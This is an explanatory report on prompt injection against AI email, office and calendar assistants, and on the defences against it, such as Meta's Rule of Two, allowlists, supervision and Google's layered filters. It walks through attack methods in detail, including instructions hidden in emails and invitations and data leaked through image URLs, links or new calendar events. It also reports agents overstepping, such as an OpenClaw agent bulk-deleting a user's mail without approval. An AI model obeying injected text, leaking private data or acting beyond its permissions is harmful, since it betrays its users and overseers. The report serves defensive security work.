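# AI assistants that need private data, untrusted input and outbound action at once

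## Why email and office assistants combine private data, untrusted input and outbound action

An email or office assistant is a large language model with access to a person's mailbox, calendar and files. Software tools let it search them, draft text and take actions such as sending a message. Developers call a model that acts through tools an agent.

Suppose a parts supplier emails a purchasing manager to ask how many units the company will need next quarter. The number is in a private spreadsheet that also contains the highest price the company would pay and quotes from the supplier's competitors. The manager tells the assistant to answer the supplier using that spreadsheet. The assistant opens the email, looks up the number and sends a reply.

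Each step brings in one ingredient. The email is *untrusted input*, meaning any content that an outsider could have written or altered, including invitations, shared files and web pages. The spreadsheet is *private data*, meaning information that the assistant can read and that the user would not want an outsider to have. The reply is an *outbound action*, meaning anything the assistant does that reaches beyond the session, from sending an email to loading a web address. The request is ordinary. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes a feature that pulls details from Gmail and Google Drive files into a draft, and the first use it lists is responding to customers and partners.

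### Prompt injection

Suppose someone has broken into the supplier's mail account and added a few lines to the message that are meant for the assistant and invisible to the manager. If the assistant acts on them, its reply could reveal the price ceiling along with the quantity. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

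The attack works because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the supplier's email and the spreadsheet as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Labels mark where each stretch of text came from, and developers train models to obey text under the user's label and to treat anything a tool fetches only as information.

The labels are weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only what the labels contribute. They then labeled text that sounded like a user as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still put the probability that it was user text at 76 to 88% on average. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, which succeeded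 2% of the time when the injected command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. These were mid-sized models, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work, but the result fits what attackers had already found by trial and error, which is that models often treat a command that sounds like the user as if it had the user's authority.

Developers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of a database query before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against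 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but ordinary language has no grammar that allows this, so software outside the model has to separate the two.

That claim probably doesn't hold for every possible model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes small experimental models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, that take in system instructions, user text and their own replies through separate streams. Without any security training, they resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. Future models may therefore not need to take in everything through a single stream, as present designs do.

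Conventional models have become much harder to fool. In August 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 5. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who can send email for free can still exploit a 2% success rate. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

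### The lethal trifecta

If a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, the damage depends on what the model can access. To steal data through an assistant, an attacker has to get an instruction in, find data worth taking and send it out. These steps require untrusted input, private data and outbound action respectively, so the theft is impossible if the assistant has only two of the three.

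An assistant that can read the forecast sheet and send email, but takes in nothing from outsiders, may attach the wrong file by mistake, but no attacker can steer it. If the assistant reads and answers the supplier's email without access to company files, an attacker can make it send something abusive in the company's name, but it cannot reveal the price ceiling. If it reads both the email and the sheet but cannot act outside the session, an attacker can corrupt the answer the manager sees but cannot extract the figures.

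A corrupted answer can still be expensive. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an example from the security firm Barracuda in which the sender of an invoice hid text designed to make the recipient's AI summary list a fake urgent task to change the vendor's payment details. The assistant doesn't need to send anything, because the employee reads the summary and wires the money. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that a harmful injection must end either with private data at an unauthorised destination or with untrusted content triggering a capability outside the agent's remit. Limiting an assistant to two of private data, untrusted input and outbound action defends strongly against data theft but less reliably against misuse of its capabilities.

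In June 2025 Willison described what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. His post linked to attacks of this type on seventeen products and features, going back to April 2023. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out, which doesn't stop the model from following the attacker's instructions. New attacks continue to appear. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 5 December a new group of attacks that succeed without the victim clicking anything.

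Willison argues that filters claiming to catch 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web application security, because a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways and an attacker needs only one that passes. He advises people who connect tools for themselves to avoid the combination entirely. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running collection of notes on the subject, he repeats through 2025 and 2026 that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that outbound action is generally the easiest to remove. He also found an earlier version of the idea in the security rules for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Since 2019, these rules have limited code to no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from 2025, applies a similar limit to AI agents.

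### An inbox is private and untrusted at once

A tool with one job can follow the advice and lose almost none of its usefulness. One of Willison's examples is a connector that lets a coding assistant work on a company's Supabase database. The database holds secret access tokens and customer support tickets, so an attacker can file a ticket that gets the assistant to copy the tokens into a reply, where the attacker can read them. Supabase recommends setting the connector to read-only. The assistant then can't write to the ticket, but a developer who only wants a list of the latest tickets can still get one.

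A general assistant cannot do without any of the three. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* lists among its functions summarising a thread, suggesting responses, finding information in earlier emails and Drive files, and creating calendar events. Most of these functions involve reading the mailbox, which holds contracts, salaries, medical appointments and password resets, and also accepts text from anyone who has the address. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), a small developer's account of its own email tool, calls the inbox "a dialogue-box that strangers can write into". The mailbox therefore supplies both private data and untrusted input, and no setting on the assistant will separate them, because blocking the untrusted input would mean blocking the mail.

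An assistant that read only mail from trusted senders would miss suppliers writing for the first time, and receiving such mail is a good part of what an inbox is for. It would still read mail from a trusted supplier whose account somebody had taken over. Mail that appears to be internal can also be malicious. Mascellino describes a phishing email, analysed by Barracuda, that showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient and looked like routine internal correspondence.

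Replying is the third ingredient, outbound action. In the supplier's case, the legitimate task and the theft follow the same steps. In both, an outsider asks for something, and the assistant finds it in a private file and sends it to them. The two differ in which spreadsheet cell goes into the reply and whether the manager would have agreed to it, and the assistant's list of permissions includes neither detail.

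David C passes on a sound rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has opened the supplier's email may do only what the supplier could do. The supplier cannot open the forecast sheet, so the assistant cannot carry out the manager's request.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against very broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Yet that is a fair description of what people want an email assistant to do. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a test that gave an agent nearly the same instruction, to check the user's emails and handle what was needed. An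 attacker posing as a business partner had sent a message to the inbox, and the agent gathered audit-related email and sent it to the attacker. The attacker in this test knew which add-ons the agent had, which a real one might have to guess. But none of the add-ons was malicious, and inspecting them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Some products handle more than email. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, says that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reached hundreds of thousands of installations within weeks, has all three properties. The survey calls the weakness structural and says that better-worded instructions to the model can't fix it alone.

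### Removing, narrowing and supervising

A designer who accepts that the model can be fooled has three ways to limit the consequences, and vendors tend to mix them.

*Removing* an ingredient means the assistant does not have it at all during the session. The read-only database connector is an example, and Considus likewise left some tools out of its email product instead of guarding them. Complete removal works no matter what the attacker writes, but it is harder than it sounds. An assistant that cannot send email may still have several other ways to leak data. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

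*Narrowing* keeps the ingredient but restricts it, usually with an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted senders, recipients or web domains with everything else blocked. Considus refuses certain recipients based on where the assistant found the address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so software caps the amount. Such a cap is a deterministic limit, meaning that ordinary software enforces it and no wording given to the model can change it. Narrowing fails when the limit has a gap or when the actions it allows can still cause harm.

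*Supervising* leaves the capability intact and checks each use of it. The user may have to confirm an action before the assistant carries it out, or a second automated system may do the checking. When OpenAI's software detects that ChatGPT is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Supervision removes the fewest features but depends the most on the quality of the checker. Willison observes that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading the requests.

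A drafting feature that leaves sending to the user relies on the user's supervision, though it can look like the removal of outbound action because the assistant itself sends nothing. If the user sends a draft unchanged, any private data in it still goes out, so the user's review is the only protection.

If the assistant can't open the sheet or can't reply, the purchasing manager has to do the part of the job that was worth delegating. An allowlist of recipients does not help, because the supplier's address is on it and the attacker is writing from the supplier's account. Limiting the assistant to the forecast column works better because it keeps the price ceiling out of reach, but somebody has to know beforehand which column each request will need. A person approving each reply would probably notice a stray price in a two-line message, but would be less likely to notice one in the fortieth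 reply of the afternoon. Approval also comes too late if the assistant has already leaked the price by loading a web address that contained it while preparing the draft.

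## Meta's Rule of Two applied to an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post of 31 October that year, turns the advice to remove one ingredient into a rule for developers. An agent "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

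The properties in Meta's Rule of Two cover more than Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. Meta also counts access to systems where an attacker could do damage, and actions that change something without sending anything out, such as deleting a message.

The limit applies to each session, and a new session starts with a fresh context window that contains none of the earlier text. An assistant can therefore have all three properties over a day, as long as no single session has more than two. An injected instruction works only while it is in the context window, so clearing the window should remove it.

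That fails if something carries over between sessions. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's notes on the post, raises the question of whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state, and predicts that this will become crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratch pad. If internal changes don't count, an assistant could read an attacker's email in the morning, save its instruction in a note, and obey the note in an afternoon session that was supposed to contain only trusted material.

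Some requests need all three properties at once. Meta says the agent should not then operate autonomously and "at a minimum requires supervision". A person can supervise by approving actions, but Meta also accepts "another reliable means of validation", which could be software.

Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which they can't yet do. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The later Opus 5 does better, but some attacks still succeed.

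The Chromium rule that inspired Meta's is easier to follow. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a developer whose code handles untrustworthy input can often comply by writing it in a safer language or running it with fewer privileges, without changing what the browser does. Chromium developers still complain that the rule keeps them from shipping features, and the browser's network service, a large C++ component that parses input from anyone, remains in what they call "the doom zone". An email assistant has no equivalent of the safer language, so it can comply only by giving up something the user wanted from it.

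### Email-Bot and its three repairs

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises unread mail, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with a hidden instruction to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them using Email-Bot's tool for sending new mail. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, and Meta suggests a way to remove each one.

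Email-Bot could process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, to keep the attacker's text out of the context window. According to mbgsec, the big problem is distinguishing spam from private mail, since both arrive in the same inbox. A list of trusted senders separates them only by address, so it would still let in mail from an attacker who has taken over a trusted account.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a paper on isolating agents with the seL4 operating-system kernel, tested that case on a team of agents that processes invoices. The mailbox held two honest invoices and an email from a third supplier's usual address. This email contained a genuine invoice that matched an order on record and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving payment. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent, which could register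 payees. In one run, the accounts of the two honest suppliers were also replaced.

The researchers' fix was to put a parser between the email and the other agents. The parser is an ordinary program that extracts a few fixed fields from each message. Those fields are enough to pay an invoice, but summarising a customer's message requires the text itself, so a parser cannot help there. For such tasks, the researchers suggest denying exposed agents either private data or the ability to act, or blocking the route by which the text spreads to them.

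Meta's second fix is to run Email-Bot without access to sensitive data or systems. Meta's only example of this is a bot in a test environment, where an injected instruction would do no meaningful harm but the bot wouldn't be handling anyone's real mail.

The last fix is to restrict sending. Email-Bot could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This is probably the most practical of Meta's suggestions, and other companies give the same advice. Nylas, which sells developers a software interface to email accounts, recommends both a recipient allowlist and human approval for anything risky.

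Meta counts every repaired bot as having only two properties, although some keep a narrower form of the third. A bot that reads only friends' mail can still be attacked through a friend's hijacked account, and a bot that writes only to trusted recipients still sends mail. Meta treats a travel assistant similarly, and mbgsec comments approvingly that this limits what the agent can put into its outbound actions, whereas Willison would block those actions. Counting a narrowed property as removed makes the rule much easier to follow, but two assistants can both satisfy it while one is far better protected. Human approval appears in Meta's post twice, as a way of getting down to two properties and as the condition for keeping all three.

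### Eight tasks

How much a restriction limits an assistant's usefulness depends on what people ask it to do. The table below lists eight ordinary requests and shows which of them need private data, untrusted input and outbound action. The table is only an illustration, because the requests are made up and not weighted by how often they come up. A different eight would give different totals.

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound action |
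|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread mail | the messages | the messages | none |
| Answer a supplier from a private file | the supplier's email | the file | the reply |
| Schedule a meeting with an outsider | the outsider's messages | the calendar | replies and an invitation |
| Look up tomorrow's visitor on the web | web pages | the calendar | web requests |
| Forward an emailed receipt to the accountant | the receipt | the mailbox | the forwarded email |
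| Send the team a report from one's own notes | none | the notes | the email |
| Check flight prices without personal data | web pages | none | web requests |
| Follow a confirmation link in an email | the email and the page | the mailbox | loading the link |

Five of the eight entries need private data, untrusted input and outbound action. A web search counts as an outbound action. The mail summary involves no outbound action only if the program displaying it doesn't load images from the web. The notes are free of untrusted input only if nobody has pasted a stranger's text into them.

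The next table shows how many tasks an assistant can still finish under each restriction. The lists of trusted contacts include the supplier, the accountant and the team, but not the outsider, the shop that issued the receipt or the website that sent the confirmation link. Both lists cover only email, so an assistant that depends on them has no web access.

| Restriction | Tasks the assistant still finishes | Total |
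|---|---|---|
| No untrusted input | team report | 1 |
| No private data | flight prices | 1 |
| No outbound action | mail summary | 1 |
| Mail from trusted senders only | supplier's answer, team report | 2 |
| Only the private data that the user hands over | scheduling, visitor, team report, flight prices | 4 |
| Sending to trusted recipients only | mail summary, supplier's answer, receipt, team report | 4 |
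| Human approval of every outbound action | all | 8 |

Completely removing any one ingredient leaves the assistant able to do only one of the listed tasks, and a different one each time. The tie is exact because the list happens to include one task for each pair of ingredients. The loss of most tasks depends less on the choice of list, because people use email largely to answer people outside the organisation, which tends to need all three ingredients.

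The softer restrictions allow more tasks but give weaker protection. With a list of trusted senders, the assistant can also summarise some of the unread mail, but not messages from strangers, which the user may most want sorted. If the user supplies the private data, the assistant can arrange a meeting from a few free slots, but the user has to check the calendar first. The assistant is little help in answering the supplier, because the user would have to find the figure, which was the work to be done. With a list of trusted recipients, the assistant can still find the figure and reply, but there is still a risk that someone has hijacked the supplier's account.

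With human approval, the assistant can do all eight tasks, but it has to ask the user at least once in seven of them. Forwarding the receipt takes one approval. Arranging a meeting may take four or five, and comparing flights could take dozens if every page needs approval.

Meta's rule is more flexible than any single row because it limits each session, not the whole product. An assistant could start a fresh session for each task with only the ingredients that task needs. It would then summarise mail, send the team report and check flights unattended, and would need supervision for the other five. Something has to choose the ingredients before the assistant reads anything untrusted, so it can use only the user's request. "Check flights to Lisbon" is specific enough for that, but with "Deal with my inbox" the assistant has to read the mail to learn what the task involves.

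### Switching during a session

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, if the switch breaks the path from the attacker's text through the private data to the outside. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then makes a one-way switch in which it gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate.

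If the user types in the visitor's name and wants only what is on the web, the assistant needs no private data and can work unattended. If the user also wants to know what the visitor has written in earlier emails, the assistant searches the web first, with no access to the mailbox. Software then turns off the web and every means of sending for the rest of the session before opening the mailbox. The assistant finds the old correspondence and writes a briefing.

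An injected instruction from one of the web pages would still be in the context window and might distort the briefing. An attacker could not use it to steal private data, because the assistant has no way to send anything out once it has that data. Turning the web back on would remove this protection, so the switch has to be one-way. With the visitor added, the assistant can do four of the eight tasks unattended.

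The order of the steps matters. If the assistant opens the calendar to find out who is coming and then searches the web, the day's appointments are in its context window during the search. A malicious page could then make it load a web address that contains those appointments.

An email assistant can't follow the safe order of finishing with untrusted material before reaching private data, because opening an inbox brings in private messages and strangers' text in one step. From the first message onward, outbound action is the only one of the three properties that can be switched off, and the last step, replying, is an outbound action.

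Microsoft (2026) describes software that makes such decisions automatically. In its example, an agent reads a malicious report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent can still open a private file, but the software then blocks it from posting a public comment. A developer can choose to have such actions held for approval instead. An inbox assistant under the same kind of control would probably have nearly every reply blocked or held for approval.

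Starting a new session for the reply helps if very little passes into it. Suppose one session reads the supplier's email and passes on only a part number and a quarter. A second session, which never sees the email, looks up that entry in the forecast, and ordinary software inserts the figure into a standard reply. An attacker in the supplier's account could ask about a different part but could not ask for the price ceiling. If the first session instead passes on a free-text account of what the supplier wants, that text can carry the injected instruction into the second session. Research designs such as CaMeL apply this separation more generally, but they completed fewer tasks in tests as a result.

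### Untrusted input with the power to change things

Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, two days after Meta posted it. He thought that by including changes of state, the rule covered the kinds of damage his lethal trifecta leaves out, and he called it the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable.

Willison then objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the overlap between untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". He wrote that this pair can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the simplicity of a rule of two.

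Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property concerning private data also covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without that property, such as one in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for the user's security. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but much of the difficulty now lies in deciding which systems count as sensitive. If they include every system in which an attacker could do serious damage, an agent without access to them is harmless almost by definition. For an email assistant, the user's own account surely counts. Meta lists phishing messages to the user's friends as a possible attack on Email-Bot, and an attacker can send those without any secrets if the assistant can send from an address the friends trust. An assistant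 that reads strangers' mail and answers from the user's account therefore has all three of Meta's properties, even if software hides every older message from it. The flight search has two, but it would have all three if the browser were signed in to an account with a saved payment card.

An attacker can benefit even if the assistant reveals nothing. For example, loading a confirmation link can approve a sign-in or a change of contact address.

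Some of this harm doesn't depend on an injection. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) points out that under the classical definition of integrity, untrusted inputs must not influence trusted outputs. A useful agent breaks this rule by design, because it pays the amount on an invoice and replies to an email's sender. Dongol therefore compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

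Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the invoice tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, and the agent obeys, it makes a payment that the reference agent would never make. If the text instead tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, obeying gives the attacker nothing new, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as payee. Even an assistant that no injection could fool would send that money, so to stop the payment somebody has to compare the payee with a record that the sender of the invoice can't edit.

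### Background work and Meta's own assistant

Meta conceded that some highly sought-after uses would be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. For existing products, Meta still preferred ordinary software limits and human approval, but it planned to research whether other AI agents could do the supervising.

An email assistant is appealing largely because it can work in the background. If it stops at the first reply and waits until morning, it is of little use to someone who wants meetings arranged overnight.

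Less than a year later, in September 2026, Meta released a product of this kind called Muse, a personal agent that connects to email and other services. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that the Meta team had never before given software access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line and left it to work alone, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". The designers assumed that attackers might control the agent through the data it reads. Muse runs in an isolated part of a cloud computer and never receives real passwords. Everything it exchanges with the outside world goes through a component called the Sentinel, which Muse cannot override.

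Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that a separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does on the internet, and that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can do lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again, because executives worried that people who have to approve every small action will do so reflexively. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

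Muse thus has all three properties and relies on the exception for supervised agents. A person supervises the sensitive actions, and the Sentinel monitors all traffic. It is hard to judge from Meta's description whether the Sentinel is a reliable means of validation. Meta evidently doesn't consider the problem solved, since it pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

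Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes an early complaint about Muse that involved no reported attack. A man asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and he says it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left without it because Muse hadn't told the man that anyone was coming. Muse's mistake was when and on what terms it shared the address. A seller who offers collection has to give out an address at some point, so a blanket ban on sharing addresses would also have blocked a proper sale.

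Supervision also has to be outside the agent's control. securityv0 (2026) recounts that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail inbox in February 2026. By her account, she had told it to suggest actions but not carry them out without approval. She believes the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its context window, after which it began deleting her email in bulk, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her approval requirement was only a sentence in the model's input. If the software had blocked deletions until she confirmed them, her email would have been safe even after the agent lost the instruction.

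### A read-only email agent

Martin Fowler, who writes about software development, says in *Agentic Email* (2026) that he has heard of people, some of them very senior, whose agents read all their email, decide what to ignore and send some of the replies on their own. He understands the attraction, because his own email constantly distracts him from interesting work. But he also finds the practice frightening, partly because so many services reset passwords by email. An attacker could request a reset, get the agent to forward the message and delete the original, and then take over the account.

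One person Fowler spoke to gives the agent read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. It can draft replies and propose other actions, but it puts them in a text file for a person to review. The file is plain text because HTML can hide instructions from the reader. The agent still combines private data with untrusted input, but it can't take outbound action. Fowler judges that this takes it out of the danger zone without eliminating all risk, and that it is "far less capable than full agentic email".

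Of the eight tasks, this agent finishes only the mail summary. It can draft the reply to the supplier, a message proposing meeting times and the report to the team. The user then copies each draft into an email, addresses it and sends it. The agent can find the receipt, but the user has to forward it. It cannot look up the visitor, check flights or follow the confirmation link.

The user also gives up some smaller conveniences. An agent with read-only access can't archive newsletters, label invoices or delete spam. It can't add a meeting to the calendar, even after both sides have agreed on a time. The user has to be involved in every reply, so nothing goes out overnight.

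In return, no injected instruction can make the agent send anything. The attacker's best remaining option is to make the agent write a misleading summary, or hide a private figure in a draft that the user copies without noticing. That mistake is less likely when the user reviews drafts in a text file than when they click through a series of pop-up requests, because they have to copy the text of each message before sending it.

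## Google's Gemini and calendar invitations from strangers

Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have used calendar invitations to attack Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read a user's Google Calendar. The user and a few colleagues write most of what is on a calendar, so a calendar assistant seems better suited to giving up untrusted input than to giving up outbound action, as the read-only email agent does.

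### How a stranger's text gets in

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them a Google Calendar invitation. If the recipient's calendar is set to accept invitations from everyone, one of three options, the event appears on it immediately, even if the recipient never opens the accompanying email. The sender writes the event's title and description. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that email security companies have warned of a sharp rise in malicious invitations. As the title suggests, an event can stay on the calendar after a mail filter has caught the email.

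The text in the stranger's invitation has no effect until the user asks Gemini about their day. Gemini's main model then passes the request to a calendar agent, which has tools for reading and changing events. The agent returns the calendar entries, including the title the stranger wrote and the user's private appointments. The main model can also call on agents for email, files and phone apps, so a question that only requires reading the calendar brings together private data, untrusted input and outbound action.

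Google had anticipated part of this problem. Only the main model can start another agent, and agents don't share their working context. But the calendar agent has to return what it found for the user to get an answer, and that includes whatever the stranger wrote.

### Fourteen attack scenarios

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this route on the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. Using only their own accounts, they put instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked ordinary questions, such as what was next on the calendar.

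Their 14 scenarios fall into five classes. In the simplest, the injected text changes what Gemini tells the user for the rest of the session, for example by adding spam or a phishing link. The text can also make Gemini save a false entry in its long-term memory, misuse the calendar agent's tools to delete a meeting, call a different agent, or open other apps on an Android phone. Some attacks had physical effects, such as opening a window, switching on a boiler or streaming video of the user over Zoom.

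Two scenarios were data thefts. In one, Gemini put the titles of six of the user's meetings into a web address and opened it in the phone's browser, so the site's owner could read the titles in the site's logs. In the other, it leaked the subject line of an email in the same way, again without sending a message.

To rate the risks, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyberattacks on cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, on a five-step scale from negligible to critical. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, from 0 to 3 (easiest for the attacker), for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement the attack needs. A matrix then converts impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

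An attacker with a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and the victim's email address could prepare any of these attacks in under a day. Nearly all of them therefore averaged at least 2.5 and counted as "very likely", so the risk ratings differ mostly because of impact. The researchers rated email theft a critical risk and theft of meeting details a very high one. They put the share of threats rated high or above at 73%, but their list has 10 of 14, which is 71%. Both figures describe the scenarios they chose to examine, not how often an injected instruction works. One of the four critical risks is a worm that spreads through the victim's contacts, which they argue attackers could build from the email theft.

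The researchers also estimated the risks that would remain if Google adopted their proposed defences. The defences included asking the user before Gemini starts another agent because of outside content, and comparing what Gemini would do with and without that content. The researchers judged that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. On those assumptions, they rated no risk higher than medium.

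This estimate is fragile. The six new scores average 1.17, and an attack counts as "unlikely" only below 1.2. If preparation took just under a month instead of several, the average would cross that threshold, and the six worst risks would be rated high instead of medium.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to respond. In a statement that the researchers printed with their study, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had carried out attacks on live products and sent videos to Google. Google still made the fixes a priority. It asked users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and said the defences were robust against them.

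### GeminiJack and the notification attack

In June 2025, the security firm Noma found a similar weakness in Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's own mail, calendars and documents. Noma called it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that the attacker planted instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email. When an employee ran a routine search, Gemini retrieved the instructions along with the other results and followed them, searching for sensitive material. It put what it found into the address of an image, which the employee's browser requested from the attacker's server.

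Google fixed the problem by November. It changed how Gemini Enterprise retrieves content and separated that product from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. Noma, which published its account on 8 December, wrote that the fix addressed the way the model confused content with instructions. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the fix would stop a differently worded attack.

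Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), posted that same June, says that Gemini does not display external images. Attackers therefore should not have been able to use images to send data out of Gemini, and a known attack on Microsoft's Copilot would not work on it. The post covered the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's suite of office software. GeminiJack affected a separate product, and even a completely reliable limit of this kind protects only the products that have it.

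SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, found that Gemini could also be attacked through message notifications on a phone, and reported this in August 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google confirmed in November that better content classifiers had mitigated the attack.

### When writing an event sends data out

On 19 January 2026, the security firm Miggo published an attack that used calendar invitations to extract private data through Gemini, after Google had fixed the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its description. Later, the user asks Gemini whether they are free on Saturday. Gemini reads the calendar, writes a summary of the user's private meetings into the description of a new event, and replies that it's a free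 time slot. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said that in many company set-ups the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

Gemini leaked the data by adding an event to the user's own calendar, which other people could already see. It contacted nobody and loaded no web address, so a rule against outgoing mail and web requests would not have stopped the theft. Whether adding an event is an outbound action therefore depends on sharing settings that the user or an administrator may have chosen years earlier. The same is true of adding a comment to a shared document. Adding a guest to an event is more clearly an outbound action, because Calendar can then email the description to that guest.

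Someone who can see only when the user is busy gets no event details, so the most likely attacker here is a colleague or a contractor with a company account rather than a complete stranger.

The user had only asked a question, which Gemini could answer without write access to the calendar. If software had withheld the tool for creating events, based on the user's request and before Gemini read the calendar, the theft would have failed and the user would still have gotten an answer. That won't work when the user asks Gemini to find a free hour and book it, because the session then has to read the calendar and write to it. Software could still hide the new event's details from everyone else until the user has looked at them.

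### Google's layers of defence

Google combines several defences so that one may stop an attack that another misses. The table draws on Google's June 2025 post and an April 2026 update, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

| Defence | How it works | Deterministic limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Machine-learning models look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out | No |
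| Reminders to the model | Text placed around the content tells Gemini to keep to the user's task | No |
| Model hardening | Google trains Gemini on examples of attacks | No |
| Image blocking | Software refuses to display external images | Yes |
| Link redaction | Software removes links that Google's detection flags as suspicious | Partly |
| User confirmation | Gemini asks before certain actions | Yes, for the actions it covers |
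| Tool chaining policies | Software restricts which tools Gemini may use in combination | Yes |

The classifiers' main weakness is that they can miss a malicious instruction that looks plausible by itself. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Miggo's attack evaded detection this way. A user might well ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings and save the summary in an event. Legitimate invitations also contain instructions, such as a request to read the agenda or add slides to a folder, so a classifier can't reject every invitation that contains one.

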